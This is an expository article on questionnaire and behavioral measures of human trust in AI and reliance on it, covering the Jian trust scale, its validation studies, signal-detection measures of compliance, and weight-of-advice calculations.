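# Measuring Human Trust and Reliance on AI: Questionnaires and Behavioral Measures

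## What trust and reliance are, and what a measure of them must show

Psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know whether people expect an AI system to serve them well, whether people act on its output, and whether either response fits the quality of the system. They give people questionnaires, observe whether people follow the system's advice, have them stake money on it, and record eye movements and bodily signals. The results often disagree, partly because "trust" can mean several different things.

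In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system classifies chest X-rays. The night doctor thinks poorly of it but acts on its classifications because no radiologist is in the building before eight. The day consultant praises the system to visitors and would rate it highly on a questionnaire, but he writes down the diagnosis he had in mind before he looked at the screen. A researcher who measured only behavior would conclude that the night doctor trusts the system and the consultant does not, while one who used only a questionnaire would conclude the reverse.

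The night doctor does not trust the system. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. She does rely on the system, however. Reliance is the behavior of acting on an AI's output or handing it a task, so an observer can record it without asking her anything. Her intention to use the system is separate from her reliance on it, since she may plan to drop it the day the hospital hires a night radiologist. Her trust, reliance and intention do not establish whether the system is trustworthy, meaning accurate and safe enough to deserve trust. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, because a system can have either without the other.

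### From belief to behavior

One of the most widely cited definitions comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine. Vulnerability matters for experiments because someone who loses nothing when the system is wrong has little need to trust it. A laboratory task without stakes may therefore measure something else, such as curiosity or a wish to finish early.

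Lee and See built their account on a theory by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. The night doctor believes that the system missed two cases of pneumonia last week. This lowers her trust and makes her reluctant to use the system, but she uses it anyway because the radiology department is empty. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

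*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) presents an older model of where trust comes from. It was written about managers and employees, and researchers have since adapted it to machines. A person judges the other party on ability (the skills that count in a given domain), benevolence (wishing the person well, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (following principles the person accepts). These perceptions, together with the person's general propensity to trust, produce trust, which Mayer and colleagues define as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the other party does, whether or not one can monitor or control it. In the model, people take a risk only when they act on this willingness, and they act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The outcome then changes how they see the other party's ability, benevolence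 and integrity.

The night doctor doesn't fit that threshold rule well. Her trust is low and she sees a high risk in acting on a wrong classification, yet she acts because waiting until morning seems even riskier. The rule includes only the risk of acting. Elsewhere, Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate without trust. A study that infers trust from reliance therefore has to give people a real alternative, such as deciding alone without any added disadvantage.

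The two models also differ on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that automation research prefers "attitude" because theories of technology acceptance hold that attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape use. The difference affects how questionnaire answers are interpreted. Agreement with "I would let this system decide for me" indicates trust under Mayer and colleagues' definition, but an intention under Lee and See's. An exhausted doctor, for example, might agree while thinking the system mediocre. Many questionnaires also include statements about perceived trustworthiness, such as "The system is reliable". Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can, or should, fully separate a person's view of a system's capacities from trust in it, though they note that ratings of the two do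 not match perfectly.

Mayer and colleagues say researchers should measure willingness with a survey or similar method, but measure risk taking only by observing what people do. They treat monitoring as a sign of less risk taking. By that standard, a doctor who accepts the AI's classification only after studying the X-ray herself has taken less risk than her agreement with the AI suggests.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

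Many systems give a signal only when something seems wrong, so people can respond to the signal or to its absence. Joachim Meyer (not the Mayer of the organizational model) distinguished these two responses in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Meyer uses "reliance" more narrowly than usual, to mean taking no precautions while the alarm is silent, which would be clearer as "relying on silence".

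The two responses call for different information. How far to comply depends on the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the probability of a fault given an alarm. How far to rely on silence depends on the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that all is well given no alarm. Suppose that a fault occurs in one hour out of a hundred, and that the alarm catches 90% of faults but also sounds in 10% of the hours without one. Then:

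PPV = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

NPV = (0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999

An operator would be right to doubt any single alarm but feel safe when none sounds. One question about "trust in the alarm" would combine these two judgments in a single answer.

Whether people keep them apart is a matter for experiment. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. In some blocks of trials a red cue (target present) or a green cue (target absent) came before each image, with green standing in for silence. In other blocks the students worked unaided. The team computed how much evidence a student required before declaring a target, using a quantity from signal detection theory:

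c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into units of the normal distribution, and a lower c means a greater tendency to answer "yes". Compliance is c without cues minus c after a red cue. Relying on silence is c after a green cue minus c without cues. For either measure, zero means the cue did not change c.

Compliance with red cues did not differ detectably between students whose green cues were right 75% of the time and those whose green cues were right 95% of the time. But false alarms did reduce reliance on the green cues. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave the green cues no weight, even though the green cues were right 90% of the time. With 15 students in each condition, the absence of an effect on compliance is weak evidence, but the effect on reliance on the green cues was clear (p = .004). In every condition, students distinguished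 targets from non-targets less well than they would have by simply following the cues.

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, needs measures of this kind because it depends on human judgment. People rate the answers models learn from, check AI agents' work, and correct or stop systems that go wrong. A rater who accepts a false answer because it sounds competent rewards the model for producing it, and a reviewer who rejects correct output wastes good work. An overseer can also miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Everett and colleagues cite simulated flight tasks in which AI recommendations led people to make more errors of commission (doing the wrong thing) and omission (failing to do the right thing). Asking overseers how much they trust the system would not show which of them are making such errors.

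### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Some philosophers hold that "trust in AI" is a confused idea. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three accounts of trust between people. On the rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do something, whatever their motive. On the affective account, the truster also counts on the other person's goodwill, and on the normative account, on their sense of obligation. Under these two accounts, a person who fails us can also betray us. All three accounts require the truster to have confidence in the other party, believe it competent, and be vulnerable to what it does, and these conditions can hold when the other party is an AI. But an AI feels no goodwill and bears no responsibility for its actions, so only the rational account fits it, and Ryan regards that as reliance rather than trust. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting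 AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

The argument holds only if trust is reliance plus some extra ingredient, and Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, replies that no proposed ingredient accounts for trust even between people. A child trusts a parent without any calculation, while a professional may trust a colleague's competence with little thought of goodwill. In medicine, *Intentional machines* defends a notion of trust in AI against the objections that people cannot trust such systems and that they should not.

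Everett and colleagues answer as psychologists that people may treat AI as though it could take part in a relationship of trust, even if it cannot, and the evidence suggests that they do. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people think and talk about AI, but not whether they are right to do so. Mayer and colleagues' earlier definition of trust also depends on perception, since it covers any party that the trusting person perceives as acting with a will of its own.

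Ferrario prefers to treat trust as a property of reliance. A person who relies on a system trusts it more if they monitor it less or are more confident that it will succeed. In his example, a lung specialist named Bob follows his AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, as his colleagues do. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He therefore trusts the system less than his colleagues do, although his reliance on it is as good as theirs.

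These positions imply different measures. If Ryan is right, researchers should measure behavior, and a questionnaire about an AI's sincerity records a mistake that people make about machines. For Everett and colleagues, a questionnaire measures a real state of mind and should cover moral qualities as well as performance. On Ferrario's account, researchers should record how much people check the AI (time spent, second opinions sought) and whether their reliance was correct.

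Checking is useful to record, but it misleads when people have no chance to check. The night doctor monitors very little at three in the morning, so by that measure alone she would seem to trust the system a great deal. Confidence, the other part of Ferrario's account, corrects this error, but the simplest way to learn how confident she is would be to ask her, which again requires a questionnaire. Ferrario also concedes that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically. On this account, the consultant who never acts on the advice would have no trust to measure, despite his high opinion of the system. The psychologists' position is the most workable for research on deference because it allows attitude and behavior to differ, so researchers can study the difference.

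### How to judge a measure

Trust is a latent construct, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from things they can observe, such as answers on a questionnaire. They therefore need evidence that the answers are consistent and reflect trust rather than something else.

For a measure, as opposed to a machine, reliability means consistency. Researchers may give people the same questionnaire twice and compare the results. More often they check whether answers to its different questions rise and fall together, and summarize this with a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha, where values near 1 mean close agreement. In the comparison of scales by Everett and colleagues, a three-question scale has an alpha of 0.97 and a four-question scale has an alpha of 0.70. The higher figure does not make the three-question scale better, because questions with nearly the same meaning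 will get similar answers whether or not they measure trust.

A trust questionnaire has construct validity if it measures trust. One kind of evidence for this is convergent validity, which means that scores on the new scale agree with scores on established measures of the same construct. Another is predictive validity, which means that scores predict a later outcome, such as whether people follow the system's advice. A scale can have the first without the second. If people's reliance did not depend on their trust, two trust questionnaires could agree perfectly without predicting what anyone did. This would not prove the questionnaires faulty. On Lee and See's account, even a perfect measure of trust would predict reliance imperfectly, because workload, self-confidence and the lack of alternatives also affect behavior.

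Researchers usually report such agreement as a correlation, r. To compute it, they express each person's two scores as distances from the group averages, in standard deviations, multiply the two distances, and average the products over everyone. The result ranges from −1, where one score falls along an exact straight line as the other rises, to +1, where both rise together along such a line. At 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45, in England, between people's propensity to trust other people and their propensity to trust automation. Its square is about 0.20, so the first propensity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the second. An r of 0.30 accounts for only 9%. A correlation does not establish that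 one thing causes the other, and inconsistent measurement of either score tends to pull r toward zero.

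## Trust questionnaires and how they are validated

Researchers who use an existing questionnaire to measure trust in a machine most often choose the 12 statements that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. The scale has several names, including the Checklist for Trust, the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, call it the most frequently used questionnaire with a cited source. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found it in about 22% of 173 experiments. Much of what psychologists report about trust in machines therefore depends on how well the scale measures it.

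### From 138 words to 12 statements

The statements in earlier questionnaires came from theories of trust. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, started instead from the words that people associate with trust and distrust.

They collected 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related to trust, negatively related or unrelated, and described trust and distrust in their own words. The team dropped 60 words, either because most students considered them unrelated or because the students contradicted each other, as they did on "assertion". It kept some words rated unrelated, including "familiarity", because earlier questionnaires had used them. The team then added 38 new words from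 the students' descriptions. Their report gives the resulting total as 96, although 138 minus 60 plus 38 is 116.

Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, others for trust in automated systems or trust in general. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were in the top five for all three kinds of trust, and "familiarity" was also in the top five for automated systems. The team kept 15 words close to trust and 15 far from it. Another 30 students, ten for each kind of trust, then rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of these words.

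The team first tried to turn the ratings into a questionnaire using factor analysis, which looks for groups of variables that rise and fall together and attributes each group to an underlying factor. For trust in machines, it produced eight factors that were hard to interpret. Two words, such as "honor" and "familiarity", can be equally close to trust without being close to each other.

The team therefore turned to cluster analysis of the similarity ratings. The procedure starts with 30 separate words, joins the two most similar, and keeps joining words and groups until all of them are in one tree. The researcher then cuts the tree at a chosen level of similarity, and the groups at that level are the clusters. Jian and colleagues chose a level that gave about as many groups as the factor analysis had suggested, and wrote one statement for each of the 12 clusters. "Cruel" and "harm" became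 a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome. "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" became the statement that the system is reliable.

Participants in these experiments did not rate an actual system. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalog of questionnaires at George Mason University, object that Jian and colleagues tested words rather than the final statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers also noticed that the clusters behind the statements seem to match those for trust between people. Two swapped captions may explain this. The report's text pairs "fidelity" with "loyalty" for machines, as the scale does, but the diagram labeled as human–machine trust separates them. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal. They wanted someone to vary the quality of a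 real system and check that people's ratings and their use of it dropped together.

### Scoring one respondent

Respondents rate each of the 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, I am suspicious of it, I am wary of it, and its actions will do harm. The other seven express trust: I am confident in the system, it provides security, it has integrity, it is dependable, it is reliable, I can trust it, and I am familiar with it. To calculate a single trust score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then average all 12 ratings.

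Suppose that the night doctor, who thinks poorly of the hospital's X-ray classifier, answers 2, 1, 5, 6 and 4 to the distrust statements and 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 6 to the trust statements. Then:

Reversed distrust answers: 6 + 7 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 22

Trust answers: 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 24

Trust score: (22 + 24) / 12 ≈ 3.8

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so she appears almost neutral. Without three of her answers, her average would be 3.0. Two are low ratings for deceit and underhandedness, which she does not suspect in an X-ray classifier, and reverse scoring turns them into a 6 and a 7. The third reflects how well she knows the system from using it every night, but familiarity is weak evidence of trust.

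Both problems occur in practice. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, doubt that people who get health advice from an AI can meaningfully answer whether it behaves in an underhanded way. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that the statement about familiarity had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale, between 0.33 and 0.39. This supports the view of the students in the word study who marked "familiarity" as unrelated to trust.

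Scores may also run high in general. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) reported that the scale is skewed toward positive ratings. If the skew raises everyone's scores equally, the difference between two groups stays the same, so an experimenter can still find out which of two interfaces people trust more. But an average of 5 does not establish that people trust a system, and researchers cannot compare that 5 with the system's accuracy to decide whether people trust it too much.

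### One dimension or two

Adding reversed distrust answers to trust answers makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. In their second experiment, Jian and colleagues found that a word's average rating for trust in machines correlated at −0.95 with its average rating for distrust. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension and that researchers do not need a separate scale for each.

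However, that correlation was calculated across words, not people. It shows that a word close in meaning to trust, such as "honesty", is far in meaning from distrust, but not whether a person can both trust a system and be wary of it. For example, a driver may trust her cruise control and still keep a foot near the brake in the rain.

When later researchers applied factor analysis to people's answers to the 12 statements, they tended to find two factors. *To Trust or Distrust AI* describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then filled in the questionnaire. Separate factors for trust and distrust accounted for their answers, but a single factor did not. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, though the statement about being wary of the system loaded on both, at 0.40 on distrust and 0.48 on trust (a loading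 expresses how strongly an answer is associated with a factor). They then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which statements belong to which factor and check how well that model fits the data. They compared only two versions of a two-factor model, so this analysis is not evidence against a single factor.

The split could also come from the wording. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others skim and miss that a statement is negative. Either habit makes answers to negative statements resemble each other more than they resemble answers to positive ones, even if they all reflect the same attitude. Razin and Feigh warn against factors that only separate positive from negative statements, and McGrath and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out this explanation. In the Jian scale, it is impossible to separate the effect of wording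 from a real difference between trust and distrust, because agreement signals distrust for all of the first five statements and trust for all of the other seven. Adding a statement such as "I see no reason to be wary of this system" would help, since it concerns distrust but agreement with it signals trust.

It would be better evidence if the two sets of answers predicted different things. Until that is settled, researchers lose little by reporting both averages. The night doctor's averages are 3.4 for trust and 3.6 for distrust, which describe her better than the single combined score of 3.8.

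### Other scales and what they contain

Other questionnaires are based on different definitions of trust. Kohn and colleagues describe Madsen and Gregor's scale for computer decision aids, Körber's scale for automated systems, and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Ullman and Malle designed for robots. Merritt and colleagues wrote a short scale to measure people's general attitude to machines. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trust-In-LLMs Index for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

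| Scale | Statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | 25 | How understandable, technically competent and reliable the system is; personal attachment to it; faith in it |
| Merritt and colleagues (2013) | 6 | The respondent's own tendency to trust machines |
| Körber (2019) | 19 | The system's reliability and competence, how well one understands it, familiarity, its developers' intentions, trust |
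| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (2021) | 16 | Performance and moral qualities |
| Trust-In-LLMs Index (2025) | 6 | Emotional closeness to LLMs and confidence in their work |

Two people can get the same average on one of the longer scales for different reasons. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists some of Körber's statements, including one about a company, that the developers are trustworthy, and one about automation in general, that people should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems. An engineer who admires the company but finds its product erratic could score the same as a colleague with the opposite opinions. Researchers can distinguish between them by analyzing each group of statements separately. Kohn and colleagues note that studies with Körber's scale have concentrated on the reliability and trust groups.

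The six statements by Merritt and colleagues do not mention any particular system. Respondents say, for example, whether their tendency to trust machines is high. Researchers can therefore use the scale as a baseline before respondents have seen the system, but it is a poor substitute for measuring trust in that system. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, it correlated with trust in a given AI system at between 0.41 and 0.67 when the system had performed well, but at between −0.09 and 0.15 when it had performed badly. The tendency to trust other people had no detectable correlation with trust in the AI in that study.

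The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust addresses the night doctor's difficulty with "underhanded". Its moral part concerns qualities that a simple machine may lack, so respondents can mark any statement as not applicable. An X-ray classifier then does not score higher simply because it deceives no one. The drawback is that two respondents' scores may be based on different sets of statements. When many people skip the moral part, researchers still learn that people do not think of the system in moral terms.

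For the Trust-In-LLMs Index, De Duro and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans, of whom 521 had used an LLM. They found two factors, which they named "closeness" and "reliance". Despite its name, the reliance factor measures an attitude, since they did not observe whether respondents acted on an LLM's output. The two factors correlated at 0.94, so they are barely distinct.

Some of the six statements also measure trust indirectly. One is about spending time improving prompts, which people may do because they doubt that the model will understand them otherwise. Another combines trust in the results with insistence on having the last word, so agreement could mean either, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded only to the first half. They report that LLM users averaged 14.6 points and people who had never used an LLM averaged 7.4, where 6 is the lowest possible total. But people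 who have never used an LLM are unlikely to agree that they work on their prompts, so the groups' scores would differ even if both trusted the technology equally.

### Too many scales, and altered ones

Razin and Feigh counted 62 different questionnaires in the experiments they reviewed. Researchers developed their own questionnaire in a third of the experiments, often borrowing some questions, and used a single question in about an eighth. Kohn and colleagues, who also reviewed behavioral and physiological measures, found that researchers most often measured trust with questions they wrote themselves. Typically, they ask how much the respondent trusts the system.

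Many of these questionnaires have little evidence that they are reliable or valid. According to Razin and Feigh, 24% of the 62 had no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24% had only Cronbach's alpha. Of the questionnaires that treat trust as having several parts, 54% had some analysis of both reliability and validity, compared with 17% of those that treat trust as one thing.

*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers use the Jian scale, warns that changing a component of a validated survey can easily invalidate it. Even changes that look harmless can move the average. A team might drop the statement about underhandedness because it sounds odd for a weather app, or use five answer options instead of seven, which means reverse-scored answers must be subtracted from 6 instead of 8. A reader who compares the result with an older study may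 then mistake a change in the questionnaire for a change in trust.

Kohn and colleagues recommend that researchers who need a short measure take their question from a longer, tested scale and cite that scale.

### Validation against what people say they would do

McGrath and colleagues tested the full Jian scale on AI systems and then shortened it. In Study 1, each of 270 Americans read a short scenario about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans, or a medical diagnosis app. The system had previously performed well in half of the scenarios and badly in the other half. In the bad phone assistant scenario, for instance, the top recommendation had poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. Participants then rated the scale's 12 statements and three more about whether they would follow the system's recommendation.

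Trust scores responded strongly to the system's record. For the diagnosis app, the average was 4.66 after good performance and 2.66 after bad, with a standard deviation of about 1.04 in each group. Cohen's d expresses such a difference in standard deviations:

d = (4.66 − 2.66) / 1.04 ≈ 1.9

The effect was also 1.9 for the phone assistant, and 1.6 for the car. If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 1.9 means that a randomly chosen reader of the good vignette has about a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen reader of the bad one. In Study 2, with another 270 people, the vignettes varied the system's integrity instead. The dishonest phone assistant listed sponsored plans first without saying so. Effects in Study 2 ranged from 1.5 to 2.5.

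These results show that the scale can detect large differences. The test was lenient, though, because the vignettes made it fairly obvious what to think. Users of a real system have to judge its quality from a series of mixed results, and a questionnaire that can distinguish an excellent product from a terrible one may not detect the difference between two decent ones.

McGrath and colleagues also used regression to predict people's intention to follow the system. They added the predictors in steps, starting with age, gender and education, then the tendencies to trust machines and people, then whether the vignette was good or bad, and finally the trust score. The full model explained 77% of the variation in intentions for the car, 73% for the phone assistant and 88% for the diagnosis app. Without the trust score, the model explained 35%, 42% and 64%, so trust added 42, 31 and 24 percentage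 points.

However, the outcome was a stated intention, and nobody in the study actually followed or rejected any advice. Participants said whether they would follow a recommendation just after saying whether they could trust the system, on the same kind of seven-point scale. In some conditions, a single statement such as "I can trust the system" correlated with the intention score at 0.92. Kopka and colleagues, in their own work, treat a correlation above 0.90 as a sign that two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. Readers in a pilot study perceived some risk in the vignettes, but they risked nothing themselves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions, and call for tests with actual behavior.

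McGrath and colleagues shortened the scale because researchers who follow trust over time must ask about it repeatedly, and presenting people with 12 statements each time interrupts the task and may change how they behave afterwards. The short form has three statements: I am confident in the AI assistant, it is reliable, and I can trust it. McGrath and colleagues chose the statements that correlated best with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, half of the participants answered the short form and half the full scale. The short form distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as well, with effects of 2.1 and 1.9, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 for the full scale.

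Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.97, which is less impressive than it sounds. If a questionnaire has k statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them, alpha is approximately:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

McGrath and colleagues report an alpha of 0.94 for the full 12-statement scale in their first two studies. An average correlation of 0.57 between statements is enough to produce that value. A three-statement scale needs an average correlation of about 0.92 to reach an alpha of 0.97. Razin and Feigh regard an alpha above 0.95, or even above 0.90, as a warning that statements may be redundant.

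The short form covers less than the full scale, though that may not matter to a researcher who wants a quick reading of trust. It has no statements about distrust or integrity, although its scores did fall when a vignette described a dishonest system. The two versions also give different scores. Readers of the vignette about a badly performing phone assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short form. The night doctor, who scored 3.8 on the full scale, would score 2.7 on the short form. Norms from one version therefore cannot be used for the other.

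### Validation against what people do

Kopka and colleagues compared questionnaire responses with a decision. Their own scale, Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA), measures trust and distrust in one piece of advice rather than in a system in general. They had OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 write 60 statements and used software to remove those that were too similar or did not fit consistently into a group. Ten researchers judged whether each of the remaining 28 was relevant to trust or distrust. The team kept the ten statements that at least nine judges approved, five for trust and five for distrust. Some express an expectation, for example that the advice will help the respondent make good health decisions. Others express a feeling, such as being tense about taking the advice into account.

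In the main study, 385 people in the United Kingdom each read one of 27 descriptions of real patients' symptoms. They decided whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days, or wait and look after themselves. They then read advice from an AI model, decided again and filled in the questionnaires. For 239 participants, the AI recommended what they had already chosen, so their second answer could not show whether the advice had influenced them. Kopka and colleagues looked only at the other 146 and counted participants as relying on the AI if they changed their answer to match its advice.

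Among these 146 people, reliance had a correlation of 0.35 with the TAIGHA trust statements (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49), 0.24 with the Jian scale (0.09 to 0.39) and 0.07 with a questionnaire on the general propensity to trust technology (−0.10 to 0.23). The preprint, *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)* (2025), had reported correlations of 0.37, 0.26 and 0.09. Based on the published correlations, the TAIGHA trust statements account for about 12% of the variation in reliance, the Jian scale for 6% and the propensity questionnaire for less than 1%.

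The Jian scale therefore predicted intentions very well in one study and behavior poorly in another. Part of the difference comes from the study designs. McGrath and colleagues made some systems excellent and others terrible, which spreads people's answers out and raises correlations. Kopka and colleagues recorded a single yes-or-no decision per person, which is a noisy measure of how much someone relies on AI. Even so, a researcher who had read only the vignette studies would expect the questionnaire to predict behavior far better than it did in Kopka and colleagues' study.

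Kopka and colleagues attribute TAIGHA's advantage to its focus on the person's attitude to specific advice, whereas older scales focus on the qualities of a system. The explanation is plausible, but the advantage itself could be due to chance. The two scales correlate at 0.67 in the full sample. If they correlate equally strongly among the 146, Williams's test, a standard way to compare two correlations from the same people, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between 0.35 and 0.24.

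Another difficulty is that participants rated their trust after making their second decision. Someone who has just changed her answer to match the AI's has a reason to say she feels comfortable following its advice, if only to be consistent. The correlation may therefore reflect the effect of behavior on trust scores as well as the effect of trust on behavior. This problem would affect TAIGHA more than the Jian scale, because several of TAIGHA's statements mention following or relying on the advice. A study could avoid it by having people fill in the questionnaire after one case and then decide about another.

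The same data help show whether distrust is simply the opposite of trust. TAIGHA's two halves correlated at −0.79, but a two-factor model fitted the answers clearly better than a one-factor model. The preprint called the two dimensions orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated, which the −0.79 correlation contradicts. The published article calls them related. If distrust were only the opposite of trust, both halves should predict reliance about equally well, but the correlation with reliance was −0.19 for the distrust statements and 0.35 for the trust statements. Williams's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for that difference in strength, again assuming that the two halves correlate among the 146 as they do in the full sample. Wording habits alone would not obviously produce such a gap. This is one result from one kind of decision, but it supports reporting trust and distrust separately, and it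 suggests that people who felt uneasy about the advice often took it anyway.

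## Weight of advice as a measure of reliance

Kopka and colleagues' participants could only keep or change their decision about seeking care, so reliance was either yes or no. When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move toward the advice. They usually use the weight of advice, which is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists it among the standard measures of reliance on AI, along with simpler ones for yes-or-no decisions.

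### Two estimates and a piece of advice

The measure comes from an experiment that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. They first used it to study advice between people and later put an algorithm in the advisor's place. The participant, or judge, begins by estimating some quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph. She then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a final estimate of her own, often with a bonus for accuracy. The researcher computes:

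weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a participant's first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and her final estimate is 50, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted 60. A final estimate of 35 gives −0.25, because she moved away from the advice, and one of 70 gives 1.5, because she went past it. Many researchers truncate values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a person who moved away from the advice gets the same score as one who ignored it.

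When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to drop the trial, even if the agreement made the person much surer of her answer. When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small change can produce a large weight. If the advice is 60, someone who moves from 59 to 62 has a weight of 3, while someone who moves from 40 to 62 has a weight of 1.1.

The treatment of small distances can change a study's result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people on a university course made forecasts with advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. Leaving out distances under five units and truncating the rest gave average weights of 0.38 for the company's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. A second calculation, which finds the single weight that best fits everyone's final forecasts, gave 0.65, 0.55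 and 0.55, so the company's AI had the highest weight instead of the lowest.

The second method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose someone ignores advice 10 units away and moves 80 units toward advice 100 units away. The weights for the two rounds are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4, but the best-fitting single weight is (0 × 10 + 80 × 100) / (10² + 100²) ≈ 0.79. The confidence intervals around the three fitted weights overlap widely, so the study does not establish which advisor people relied on most.

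### What an average weight conceals

Studies of advice between people typically report an average weight of about 0.3, and psychologists usually conclude that people favor their own opinions. In 2009, Soll and Larrick noticed that such an average may not describe anyone, because the weights in their data bunched around 0, 0.5 and 1. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. Her average weight is 0.3, though she never moves 30% of the way toward the advice. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that Soll and Larrick's participants chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in nearly half of the cases, averaged the two in about a fifth, and used some other weight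 in the rest.

Himmelstein (2022) therefore models the response in two stages. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and only a compromise has a weight between 0 and 1. This gives:

average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

People who move halfway toward the advice in 60% of cases and ignore it in the rest also have an average weight of 0.3. If a new interface raises the average to 0.4, it may have led more people to consider the advice, or led those who already did to move further toward it. A histogram of the weights would help readers distinguish these cases.

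### A steady weight

Most judge-advisor studies ask each person only a few, very different questions, so researchers have to pool data across people to see any pattern. Love and colleagues instead had 89 people make the same kind of judgment repeatedly. Participants saw a rectangle of blue and orange pixels, estimated the proportion of the colors with a slider, usually saw a recommendation, answered again, and then learned the true proportion. Each participant gave a second answer 105 times, about 80% of them after a recommendation. The recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth in the first phase, up to 10 points off in the second, and accurate again in the third. Participants were not told that a computer produced the recommendations, but Love and colleagues assume that they worked it out.

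The team compared three accounts of how people respond to advice distance, the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A person with a steady strategy moves the same share of the way toward the advice whether the gap is small or large. Someone who doubts herself when the advice surprises her moves a larger share of the way as the gap grows, and someone who doubts the machine moves a smaller share. The steady strategy fitted best for 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the third. Self-doubt fitted best for 16 in the first phase and 22 in the third, and doubt about the machine for 10 and 17. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people give distant advice more weight or less, and Love and colleagues suspect those studies pooled people with different strategies.

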